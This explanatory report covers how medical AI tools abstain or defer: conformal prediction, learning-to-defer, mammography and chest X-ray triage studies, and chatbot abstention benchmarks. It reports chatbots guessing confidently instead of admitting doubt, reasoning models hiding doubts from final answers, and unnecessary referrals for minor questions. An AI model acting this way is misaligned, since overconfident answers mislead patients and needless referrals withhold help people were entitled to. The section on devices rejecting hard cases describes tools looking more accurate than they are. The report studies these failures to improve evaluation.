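Because the guarantee is only an average, it may not hold for every group of patients. Suppose 900 of the next 1,000 patients are general medical patients, and the sets contain the right answer for 97% of them. The other 100 have just had surgery, and the sets contain the right answer for only 77% of them. The overall rate is still 95%. Rare diseases create the same problem. If 3% of patients have a clot, the sets could leave out "clot" for every one of them and still contain the right answer for 97% of all patients.

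According to Kompa and colleagues, a guarantee for each individual patient is impossible in general. A developer can run the procedure separately for surgical patients, or for patients with clots, but needs enough labeled cases in each group. The guarantee can fail when new patients differ from the ones the developer set aside, although newer versions of the procedure allow for some differences. Statisticians call the hit rate "coverage", a term that elsewhere means the share of cases a tool answers.

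### Learning when the clinician does better

Low confidence is a good reason for a tool to defer only if the person who takes the case will do better. If a program is right on 70% of the scans it gives middling scores, and radiologists are right on 65% of those same scans, deferring them makes the results worse. A method called "learning to defer" addresses this by training the tool on clinicians' past answers as well as its own.

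Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe Google's version, CoDoC, as a layer on top of an existing diagnostic program. CoDoC needs only the program's confidence score, so a hospital can use it with a commercial product that it isn't allowed to modify. It is trained on past cases, each with the program's score, the clinician's conclusion and the true answer, for example from a biopsy. CoDoC estimates how often the program and the clinician are right at each score, smooths those estimates to reduce noise, and defers to the clinician at scores where the clinician is right more often. The smoothing helped when there were few training cases, but with plenty of cases a direct search for the best thresholds worked about as well.

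The researchers tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women in England, where two radiologists read each scan and a third opinion can settle disagreements. CoDoC deferred to that whole process when the program's score was unreliable. This found as many cancers as that process alone, with 25% fewer false positives, and reduced the number of human readings per case from 2.1 to 0.7. CoDoC also deferred more often for women over 70, for whom the program was less accurate, although it had no information about their age.

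The results for tuberculosis were mixed. The team tested CoDoC with five commercial programs on chest X-rays from 23,954 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Specificity improved by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three programs, but the two best gained nothing. To see whether a more complex rule would have helped, the researchers let the system train on the test answers and use up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even then, there was almost no room for improvement. The radiologists were less accurate overall than all five programs, and the scores from the best two did not identify the cases where a radiologist would do better. A hospital could run the same check on its own records before paying people to read deferred cases.

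The mammography program became less accurate on scans from a new population at a US screening center. The team then retrained only the deferral layer, using local cases. After that, the program and radiologists together outperformed either alone, with 55% fewer human readings.

All of these tests were simulations that matched old readings with new scores, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. No radiologist received a case from CoDoC, and a radiologist who knows the software couldn't settle a scan may read it differently. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognizing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at recognizing early scarring. Routing cases between them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by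 74% to 92%.

### Mammography screening in Germany

The strongest evidence from working clinics comes from PRAIM, a study at 12 German breast screening sites. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analyzed its results from 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The software, made by the German company Vara, labels a scan only when its confidence is high. It tagged 56.7% of all scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious. Radiologists read the remaining 42% or so as usual, without a label.

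Radiologists still read the labeled scans. They first read each scan the software had labeled suspicious without help, and the software showed an alert only if they called the scan normal. This order limits automation bias because the radiologist has already formed an opinion. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about the same share of women for more tests either way. Much of the increase was in ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form of cancer that doesn't always become dangerous, so some of the extra diagnoses may not have helped the women.

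The "normal" tag was usually right. Radiologists found 45 cancers among 262,055 tagged scans, or about one in 5,800. The true number is probably higher, because this count excludes cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Among tagged scans, radiologists found cancer about half as often in the group using the software as in the other group (20 in 154,891 versus 25 in 107,164). Chance or a difference between the groups could explain this, but so could the tag making some radiologists less careful.

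Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without the software, 15% fewer women would have been called back, and the reading workload would have fallen by more than half. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the tagged scans would have gone undetected at that screening.

PRAIM was not a randomized trial. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some read the tagged scans in Vara's viewer and switched to another program for the harder ones. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, corrected for this, and their results held up under several other methods of analysis. Blake (2026) writes in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* that Vara received European certification in September 2026 to report normal screening scans without direct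 review by a radiologist. If so, clinics can now do what PRAIM only simulated, before the study's planned follow-up has shown how many cancers the tag missed.

### Software that reports normal chest X-rays

Some chest X-ray software takes the same approach without the second label. It writes a report when it rates an X-ray as almost certainly normal, and leaves everything else to a radiologist. This amounts to using only the lower limit in the cost rule.

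The developer has to set that limit cautiously, which means the software clears fewer normal X-rays. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which sensitivity was above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%. In a Danish test of Oxipit's ChestLink, which was at the low end of that range, the software recognized 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, according to the radiology news site AuntMinnie. Those 120 made up 7.8% of all the X-rays in the study. The software caught 99.1% of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*.

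*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger British study in which a different program ran silently, with no effect on care, at five NHS sites for a year. The program classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal, about 20%. Radiologists' reports disagreed on about 750 of these. More than half of the disagreements came from errors by the software that sorted the reports, and experts judged 31 of the rest to be clinically significant misses. The paper gives the miss rate as 0.05% of all X-rays, but the more relevant rate for a patient whose X-ray is classified as normal is 31 out of 12,422, or about one in 400.

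Misses also differ in how much harm they do. *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Danish study of 1,961 patients. When the threshold was set to catch at least 98% of abnormal X-rays, the software could clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable ones, with fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports. But the software's mistakes were more severe on average, probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account. The lead researcher concluded that software working alone has to be more sensitive than a radiologist. The cost rule should therefore give a miss by the software more weight than a miss by the radiologist, which lowers the limit for clearing a patient.

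Even an X-ray correctly reported as "normal" can mislead. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows. They also point out that "normal" has no agreed definition, particularly for older patients with long-standing lung changes.

ChestLink has European certification to report X-rays alone, but British radiation rules require a person to sign off each report. Two NHS trusts have used similar software as decision support since December 2022 and March 2023. *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts* (Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the software could take 20% of chest X-rays off the reporting list. With about 330,000 X-rays in the UK waiting more than 30 days for a report, that would be a real help, though the remaining list would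 contain a larger share of difficult cases.

### Risk scores from clinical notes

Models that read text need the same kind of zone. *CURA* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method for language models that predict a patient's risk from clinical notes. The method first trains the model to predict an outcome, such as death within seven days of leaving the hospital. It then trains a set of small classifiers on top of the model, with two extra penalties. One penalty is large when a prediction is confident and wrong. The other pulls each patient's predicted risk toward the actual outcome rate among the 100 or 200 patients with the most similar notes, and pulls more strongly when those patients had mixed outcomes.

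The team tested CURA on five tasks using past records from one medical center. For deaths within seven days, it cut one model's Brier score from 0.032 to 0.015. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened, so lower is better. In four of the five tasks, CURA also had the lowest rate of false reassurance, which is the share of patients who went on to have the outcome after the model had confidently rated them low risk. Ensembling and Monte Carlo dropout helped much less, and most of their predictions still showed almost no uncertainty.

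CURA's probabilities are still not ready for the cost rule. Only 0.88% of the patients died within seven days, so assigning everyone a risk of 0.88% would produce a Brier score of about 0.009, better than CURA's. CURA is good at telling higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones, which a single risk for everyone can't do, but its worse Brier score suggests that its predicted risks are off. A likely reason is that its training gives extra weight to rare outcomes, which tends to inflate predicted risks. A hospital would need to recalibrate CURA before using it to clear patients with a predicted risk below 1%.

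The uncertainty score also adds no information to the predicted risk, because Wang and colleagues calculate it from that risk. It is zero when the risk is 0% or 100% and highest at 50%. Their "low risk, low uncertainty" group is everyone with a predicted risk below about 1.3%, so an unfamiliar patient whom the model gives a risk of 0.5% will be in it too. Miller reports in *Clinical AI that is more honest about what it doesn't know* that Wang's team sees this group as a safer pool for automatic triage. A hospital that used the group this way would still need a separate check for unfamiliar patients.

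### Finding people to take the deferred cases

Suppose a hospital's imaging tool processes 400 scans a day and defers 30% of them. At five minutes each, those 120 scans take ten hours to read. One radiologist with eight uninterrupted hours could read 96, so the hospital needs either more reading time or a deferral rate of no more than 24%.

Five minutes per scan may be too low, because the scans a program defers are often the hard ones. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software spent an average of 67 seconds on scans without a "normal" tag and 39 seconds on tagged ones. If the deferred scans in the example took seven minutes each, the daily total would be 14 hours. Some days would also be worse than average. For example, a faulty scanner that pushed the deferral rate to 40% would add more than three hours to the original ten hours.

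Whether the program saves time depends on what the radiologists did before. If they used to read all 400 scans, spending ten hours instead probably saves them a lot of time. If nobody read the scans overnight before the hospital added the program, all ten hours are new work.

Staffing also affects how wide the deferral zone should be. When deferred scans wait until the next day, the delay makes each deferral more harmful, so the best zone is narrower. The hospital and the developer should work out that narrower zone in advance and agree on when to use it. Otherwise staff may raise the threshold themselves during a busy week, without knowing how many more cancers or clots the program will then miss.

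## Getting a medical chatbot to admit what it does not know

The cost rule needs a probability of disease. Imaging programs and risk models can supply one, but a chatbot answers in sentences. If it writes "this is probably a muscle strain", neither the patient nor the developer can tell from the wording whether answers like that are right 60% or 95% of the time.

Language models calculate probabilities for the next word. A doctor deciding whether to order a scan starts from a pre-test probability, the chance that the patient has the disease before the result comes back. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn against treating word probabilities as pre-test probabilities. A model might split its probability between "clot" and "embolism" when both words lead to the same diagnosis, or give a word a probability near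 1 only because it completes a stock phrase.

### Why chatbots guess

Most medical benchmarks score a model the way many exams score a student, with one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, a guess earns an average of 0.3 points and "I don't know" earns none. If a wrong answer lost one point, the same guess would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and the model would score better by abstaining.

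If a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*). That threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point and 90% for a penalty of 9. A developer who chooses between models on accuracy alone is using a penalty of zero.

Training can also teach a model to answer when it should say it doesn't know. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared copies of Tülu 3, a family of open models, released after each stage of training. The early stages used example answers and people's or other models' preferences between answers. They made the model better at declining most kinds of unanswerable question, but worse at noticing when a question left out a necessary detail. The researchers suspect that the examples included few incomplete questions. The model abstained less after a later stage that rewarded correct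 answers to math problems and other tasks a computer can check.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, get a lot of this last kind of training. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two from early 2025 with the ordinary models their developers started from. Accuracy on math and science went up, but abstention on unanswerable questions fell by an average of 24%. Doubts often appeared in the models' reasoning but not in the final answer.

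Human feedback is another possible cause, since it may teach a model to please users by giving them an answer. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the poor results on its benchmark to human feedback but doesn't test this explanation. The Tülu results are some evidence against it, since training on preferences mostly improved abstention there.

### What models do when they can abstain

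AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The paper gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, without mentioning the dog's weight. It counts a reply as an abstention if the model expresses doubt, asks for clarification or points out what it can't answer. Even by this generous definition, models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro almost never abstained when they should have on MediQ, a medical dataset with incomplete patient records. Larger versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 did no better overall than the smallest.

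Two newer benchmarks cover only medicine, and their main findings seem to conflict. Giving models a way to abstain made them safer in one benchmark, while adding "I don't know" to the possible answers led to more wrong answers in the other.

The first is MedAbstain, which Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) present in *Knowing When to Abstain*. They took multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and from AMBOSS, a study service for doctors, and made four versions of each:

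- the original question
- the original with an option to abstain
- the question with key facts removed
- the question with key facts removed and an option to abstain

The study measured uncertainty using conformal prediction with a 90% target and counted the answers in each set, with more answers indicating a less certain model. For most models, adding the option to abstain enlarged the sets far more than removing key facts did, and doing both enlarged them the most. GPT-4.1 was an exception in some tests.

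Part of this effect may come from the method, because adding an option to the list allows a larger set regardless of how the model interprets the question. Abstentions were also bound to rise, because the model could not choose to abstain until that option was listed.

Annotators reviewed a sample of the questions with missing facts and decided that abstaining was right for 78% of them. The model abstained on only 13% of those questions. When it did abstain, the annotators agreed 71% of the time. Machcha and colleagues conclude that the model rarely abstains unnecessarily, but abstaining at random would have been right about 78% of the time. The percentages could have come from a sample as small as 49 questions with seven abstentions, so the 71% is very imprecise, and the low abstention rate is the firmer finding.

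Guo and colleagues tested 17 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, on questions from Indian and US medical exams and difficult real cases from the journal *JAMA*. In the main test, they replaced the correct answer with an opt-out. On the *JAMA* cases, which also listed three wrong answers, GPT-5.2's choices depended heavily on how the opt-out was worded. It chose the opt-out about 50% of the time when the wording was "None of the Above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Picking at random would give 25%. Models chose the request for assistance least, although it is the closest of the three to a deferral.

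The researchers then offered "None of the Above" and "I don't know" together. They told the models to choose the first if they could rule out every answer and the second if they weren't sure. Across the 17 models, 5% to 9% of choices were "I don't know" and 52% to 71% were wrong answers, depending on the dataset. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

According to the abstract of *CLEAR*, including "I don't know" as an option increases wrong answers, but in the detailed results some models chose more wrong answers and others chose fewer. For GPT-5.2, wrong answers fell by 2 points on the US exam and rose by 3 points on the *JAMA* cases. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, wrong answers instead rose by 7 points on the exam and fell by 6 on the *JAMA* cases. GPT-5.2 answered only 400 questions from each dataset, so the smaller changes could easily be due to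 chance.

The set-ups also differ enough to explain most of the conflict.

| | Machcha and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they added | An option to abstain, where there had been none | "I don't know", next to an existing "None of the Above" |
| Was the correct answer on the list? | Yes | No |
| Why a model should hold back | Key facts are missing | Every diagnosis on the list is wrong |
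| Main result | How uncertain the model is and how often it abstains | How often the model picks a wrong answer |

Giving a model one alternative to a diagnosis lets it express doubt, but a second alternative mostly competes with the first. A model that moves away from "None of the Above" may choose a wrong diagnosis instead of "I don't know". The benchmarks also test different skills, because recognizing that a record has too little information is different from recognizing that a list lacks the right answer. Across the benchmarks, though, models seldom choose these alternatives when they should, which is the finding that matters most to a hospital.

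Patients don't give chatbots a list of options, so neither benchmark closely matches ordinary use. In the triage tests by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, free-text answers often made the next step depend on missing information, which a multiple-choice test would have hidden. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) instead grades free-text responses to 5,000 health conversations, using criteria that physicians wrote. One of its seven themes, responding under uncertainty, separates doubt that more information could resolve from doubt that it couldn't, and also includes questions with a clear answer, where hedging is a fault. A multiple-choice benchmark could likewise include questions that the model ought to answer.

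AbstentionBench, MedAbstain and CLEAR all predate the models released in the second half of 2026, and OpenAI has since replaced even GPT-5.2. Newer models may do better. In Yang and Wu's test, Qwen 3.8 usually asked for more information when it had little evidence, but the prompt listed asking as an option, which a patient's question normally wouldn't.

### Changing the instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell the model when to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues wrote a system prompt (a standing instruction the user doesn't see) that described when a model shouldn't give a definite answer. It increased correct abstentions in both ordinary and reasoning models without adding many unnecessary ones. The researchers still doubt that a prompt can fix a model's underlying difficulty in reasoning about uncertainty. They may be right, but a developer can add one in an afternoon. In an earlier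 experiment, GPT-4 similarly began to reject most illogical requests about drugs once the prompt allowed it to.

Other changes to the prompt did less. Machcha and colleagues found that showing the model several worked examples or asking it to reason step by step barely changed how often it abstained. In CLEAR, step-by-step reasoning raised abstention by an average of 8.5 points on the Indian exam but only 2.4 on the *JAMA* cases, which are the closest to real practice. It also lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 10 to 13 points when the correct answer was on the list.

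Chatbots tend to rate themselves too highly when asked how confident they are. In the psychiatric triage tests, they reported high confidence for every emergency they missed.

### Training on records with gaps

A developer can also train a model on cases where the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. ConfiDx, the subject of the commentary by Sui and colleagues, is the most thorough attempt so far. To build it, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, started with notes from a Boston hospital on 12 diseases with published diagnostic criteria, such as type 1 diabetes and heart attack. They masked some of the evidence in half of the notes so that those notes no longer met the criteria. They then trained four open models on about 17,000 notes. For each note, the model had to give the most likely diagnosis,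 explain it, state whether the evidence was sufficient and, if not, explain what was missing.

Before training, the best of the four models scored 6% at recognizing uncertainty. After training, the models scored between 59% and 66%, but they averaged 47% on six diseases they hadn't trained on and 50% on notes from a second health system in Minnesota.

ConfiDx was much worse at explaining what evidence was missing, scoring only 21% to 25% even on familiar diseases. A clinician who reads "evidence incomplete" without a reliable reason still has to work out which test to order.

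The researchers also compared ConfiDx with five commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7. They gave each model the true diagnosis and its criteria, and asked only whether the record contained enough evidence for that diagnosis. The test used only 20 published case reports, so one answer changes a score by five percentage points. The commercial models were right 45% to 65% of the time, while the versions of ConfiDx were right at least 80% of the time.

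Specialists working alone still did better than ConfiDx on 200 cases of the unfamiliar diseases. One group entered their own diagnoses into ConfiDx first and then used its help. They became 10.7% better at recognizing uncertainty and 26% better at explaining it, but hardly any better at diagnosis. ConfiDx's output conflicted with the specialist's diagnosis in 42 cases, and the specialist was wrong in 28 of them. A conflict is therefore a fairly good reason to recheck the diagnosis, whether or not ConfiDx's own answer is right.

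Hospitals may not need a huge collection of notes to do this. When the researchers kept only a tenth of the notes and repeated them to fill the training set, the model still scored 53% at recognizing uncertainty. Choosing suitable diseases could be harder. Zhou and colleagues left out diseases without clear diagnostic criteria, which are often the ones doctors feel least sure about. Masking a test result also creates a neater gap than those in real records, where a test may be out of date or two notes may contradict each other.

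### Looking for the missing fact

ConfiDx works from a finished record. A chatbot can ask the patient for missing information, so after each reply it has to decide whether it has enough to answer. *KnowGuard* (Dang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases this decision on outside medical knowledge instead of the model's own confidence.

They built a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, from more than 300 World Health Organization guidelines. It has about 22,000 entries and 100,000 links between them. After each reply from the patient, KnowGuard works in three steps:

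1. It searches the graph for facts related to the reply and to what it has already found.
2. It ranks those facts by how relevant they are, how well they fit the earlier findings and whether they apply to patients of this kind.
3. A language model reads the top facts and either asks another question or gives a diagnosis.

In one example, a patient had abdominal pain. The graph linked a class of HIV drugs to acute pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, and this led the system to the right diagnosis.

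The team tested KnowGuard with GPT-4, now a very old model, on 3,061 simulated patients from three datasets. GPT-4 started with only each patient's age, sex and main complaint. The table compares KnowGuard with simpler ways of deciding when to stop asking questions. The ranges cover the three datasets.

| How GPT-4 decided whether to answer | Correct diagnoses | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| No separate decision | 51–58% | 8.3–9.0 |
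| Yes-or-no decision each turn | 62–66% | 7.7–9.0 |
| Confidence score from 1 to 5 | 54–62% | 1.7–2.5 |
| Confidence scale with a description of each level | 63–65% | 4.8–5.2 |
| KnowGuard | 66–71% | 4.9–5.4 |

Having GPT-4 decide at each turn whether it had enough information raised its accuracy by 8 to 11 points, with about the same number of turns. When it instead rated its confidence from 1 to 5 with no description of what the scores meant, it stopped after about two turns and got more diagnoses wrong. Describing each confidence level fixed much of that problem with almost no extra effort.

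The graph improved results further, but more on some tests than others. All the methods did better when GPT-4 also wrote out its reasons and the researchers combined several attempts. Under those conditions, KnowGuard beat the yes-or-no method by 8.7 points on questions from African medical schools and exams, but by only 1.2 points on the US exam. Its clearer advantage was speed. A worried patient might well give up before the twelfth question, and KnowGuard needed only five to seven turns, compared with 12 to 14 for the yes-or-no method.

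Dang and colleagues call each further question an abstention, but in Yang and Wu's terms KnowGuard only asks and never defers. It has no way to hand over a patient whose answers are inconclusive. The simulated patients also answered every question truthfully from a complete record. Real patients forget which drugs they take, and the man with bromide poisoning at first told his doctors that he took no supplements.

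The "humble AI" framework from Celi's team would include that missing handover, because it can recommend a specialist as well as request tests. The framework depends on the module that scores its certainty, and GPT-4's results with the 1-to-5 score show that a simple version could work badly. Without results from patients, the framework is still unproven, but it gives a design to compare others with.

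Microsoft has tested MAI-DxO, a system that can order tests as well as ask questions. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes the study, which appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist physicians worked through the same kind of simulated cases, requesting information as they went. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

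These results are much better than KnowGuard's, although the cases and models are too different for a direct comparison. They suggest that a system that can fill gaps in a record will need to abstain less often. But they measure accuracy, and a system that is right 83% of the time could be just as confident when it is wrong. A hospital would want to know whether MAI-DxO's confidence was lower in the cases it got wrong.

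Ordering tests is also easier in a simulation, where nobody has to travel for a scan or risk a reaction to the dye. A chatbot used at home can't order a scan. If the woman with the new knee becomes breathless, the chatbot can ask whether her leg is swollen, but no answer will rule out a clot. It should send her to the emergency department without working through a long list of questions first.

### Disclaimers and useful doubt

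A chatbot's admission of doubt is useful when it is specific to the case. For example, a chatbot might write, "I can't tell whether this dose is safe without your latest kidney test. Please don't take more until a pharmacist has checked it." The patient then knows what information is missing, what to do meanwhile and who can help. A disclaimer such as "I am an AI, not a doctor" applies equally to a sore throat and a stroke, so it doesn't help anyone decide which answers to distrust.

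*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) tested whether disclaimers appear alongside the riskier answers. Across ten invented eye emergencies, the share of DeepSeek R1's answers with a disclaimer had almost no correlation with the share that could cause harm. The disclaimers would have given very little protection to a patient who was careful only when one appeared.

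Stock disclaimers have also become rarer. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 common health questions to models from several generations, three times each. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of answers. The four models from 2025 (GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) averaged 0.97%. Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about managing symptoms and mental health. They appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety, where a mistake can do harm quickly.

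The researchers report a similar drop for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included a disclaimer in 26% to 69% of its answers, depending on the type of image. Gemini alone would push a four-model average well above 1%. The decline in text answers fits the figures for each model better.

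Sharma and colleagues counted only statements that the model isn't a medical professional or can't give medical advice, so "see your doctor" didn't count. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues used a broader definition in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) and got almost the opposite result. In July 2025 they sent 227 real patient questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3. Of the 908 answers, 97% pointed the patient to a medical professional, in some cases only if the symptoms continued or got worse. So by 2025 chatbots had mostly stopped describing their own limits, but they still sent people to doctors.

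All four models recommended care more urgently when two human raters had judged the question to be more urgent, which makes their advice more useful than a fixed disclaimer. But for the 34% of questions where the raters thought online advice was enough, at least at first, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 still usually told the patient to see a doctor. This matches the unnecessary referrals in the triage tests, and it shows why a developer shouldn't count every "see your doctor" as an admission of doubt.

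Disclaimers may depend on the type of question as well as the model. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested somewhat newer models on low back pain. The models included disclaimers in 83% of 250 answers to written questions but in only 28% of 50 answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every answer to a written question and in none of their answers about images. The test was small, with five image questions per model, but a developer could easily repeat it on a current model.

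There is little evidence that people heed disclaimers. In a 2020 experiment, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) had 32 people read out questions about medicines to simulated voice assistants whose advice would have been harmful to follow. Their paper, *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, reports that people who heard a warning not to act before talking to a physician were much more likely to say that they would contact one. Whether people heard the warning was random, so it probably caused the difference. The warning was also more specific than "I am an AI", because it told people what to do.

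Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that disclaimers and tentative wording had less effect. They showed 115 people 15 short chatbot conversations about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Disclaimers made people more willing to seek a second opinion in some conversations but not in others. A tentative tone made little difference, as people generally thought the chatbot sounded confident however it phrased the answer. Developers may therefore struggle to convey doubt with words such as "may" or "possibly".

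The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because the researchers didn't vary the disclaimers independently of the other features or show the conversations in random order. Both studies recorded what people said they would do, not what they did. Neither tested a message that explained the specific reason for doubt, the kind most likely to help.

People in the survey trusted inaccurate advice less, but they often failed to spot it. For a headache with disturbed vision, 36% agreed that the inaccurate advice was accurate. A general warning to check the answer relies on a judgment that many patients can't make.

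Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting the disclaimer is better advice than including it every time. Bickmore and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people start to ignore spoken warnings when they hear too many, especially false alarms. Users are more likely to heed a chatbot's warnings if it saves them for doubtful or dangerous cases.

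The voice assistant experiment also found that people were more likely to say they would follow the harmful advice when the assistant had first repeated their question back correctly. A chatbot's good follow-up questions could have the same effect, making a patient feel understood and therefore more willing to accept a wrong answer.

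## Testing abstention before release and watching it in use

A tool that abstains can score well on a test because it skipped the hardest patients. In an appendix to its 2025 draft guidance, FDA gives the example of two hypothetical devices, A and B, that look for a skin disease in phone photographs. Both use the same diagnostic model, but A has a stricter filter for image quality. A would probably look more accurate in a test, because many of the photographs that only A rejects could be good pictures of skin that is hard to diagnose.

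FDA gives no figures for the two devices, so the ones below are invented. They assume a test on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| Patients with the disease | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the quality gate | 40 | 5 |
| Detected, out of those who got an answer | 57 of 60 (95%) | 81 of 95 (85%) |
| Found, if every rejected patient counts as missed | 57% | 81% |
| Found, if follow-up detects disease in every rejected patient | 97% | 86% |

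Suppose device A abstains on every patient that device B abstains on, plus some others. Those others include 35 patients with the disease, of whom B finds 24 and misses 11. A's sensitivity is ten percentage points higher only because the calculation leaves out those 35 patients.

A could still be the better choice, because it finds more patients than B when follow-up detects more than about 69% of the disease among the people the devices reject. But follow-up takes staff time. If A also rejects 160 healthy people and B rejects 35, a clinic has to arrange 200 further examinations with A, compared with 40 with B. A hospital with a dermatologist on site might reasonably buy A, but a rural clinic whose patients often miss second appointments should probably buy B.

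FDA recommends that developers report the share of cases the gate rejects, then recalculate accuracy as if the model would have got all of them wrong. This worst-case result is a lower limit on performance, not a forecast. FDA also recommends examining the rejected cases to check whether the gate is discarding difficult ones. A developer could ask specialists to grade the rejected images and run the model on them without acting on its answers. If the model does about as well on these as on accepted images, the gate is too strict. If it does much worse, the specialists can say whether the cause is blur or a disease that is hard to recognize.

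### How the IDx-DR trial counted rejected images

IDx-DR, which detects diabetic retinopathy, was the first AI system that FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on people with diabetes at ten US primary care sites (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The staff who took the photographs had never photographed an eye before their four hours of training. Experts at a reading center established who had the disease by grading separate photographs that covered more of the retina. The maker funded the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from the company, so nobody could adjust a threshold after seeing them.

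Of the 900 people who enrolled, 892 completed the procedures and 852 received a grade from the reading center. IDx-DR gave no result for 33 of those 852 because of poor image quality. Ten of the 33 had the disease.

Most accuracy studies report a four-cell table of positive and negative results for people with and without the disease. In *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results*, Simel, Feussner and colleagues (1987) proposed a six-cell table that also counts patients without a clear result. The IDx-DR figures fit the six-cell format.

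| IDx-DR output | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 173 | 65 |
| Not detected | 25 | 556 |
| Insufficient image quality | 10 | 23 |

Abràmoff and colleagues left the 33 patients in the bottom row out of their main accuracy figures (87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, after statistical adjustment). They accounted for these patients separately in the trial's measure of coverage, "imageability", which was 96.1%. Readers can recalculate the results with these patients included, but only if they find in the text that ten of them had disease.

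Official advice on such results predates most medical AI. In its final 2007 guidance on reporting diagnostic test results, the FDA lists discarding equivocal results as statistically inappropriate, because the remaining figures will probably be biased. It suggests, as one option, calculating accuracy twice, counting equivocal results first as positive and then as negative. Under STARD, a checklist for publishing accuracy studies, researchers should state how they handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* illustrates this item with a study that counted every such result as an error, so an unclear test in a patient with appendicitis counted as negative.

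These methods give noticeably different results for IDx-DR. The table uses the raw counts, without the trial's statistical adjustment.

| How to count the 33 patients | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 87.4% (173/198) | 89.5% (556/621) |
| As positive | 88.0% (183/208) | 86.3% (556/644) |
| As negative | 83.2% (173/208) | 89.9% (579/644) |
| As errors | 83.2% (173/208) | 86.3% (556/644) |

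The right choice depends on what happens to patients who don't get a result. If the clinic refers them all to an eye specialist, the second row applies, and the program finds slightly more disease but makes some extra referrals. If they tend not to follow up, the third row is more accurate. A sensitivity of 83.2% is below the trial's 85% target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 77% to 88%, so the trial would still have ruled out the 75% that it treated as unacceptable.

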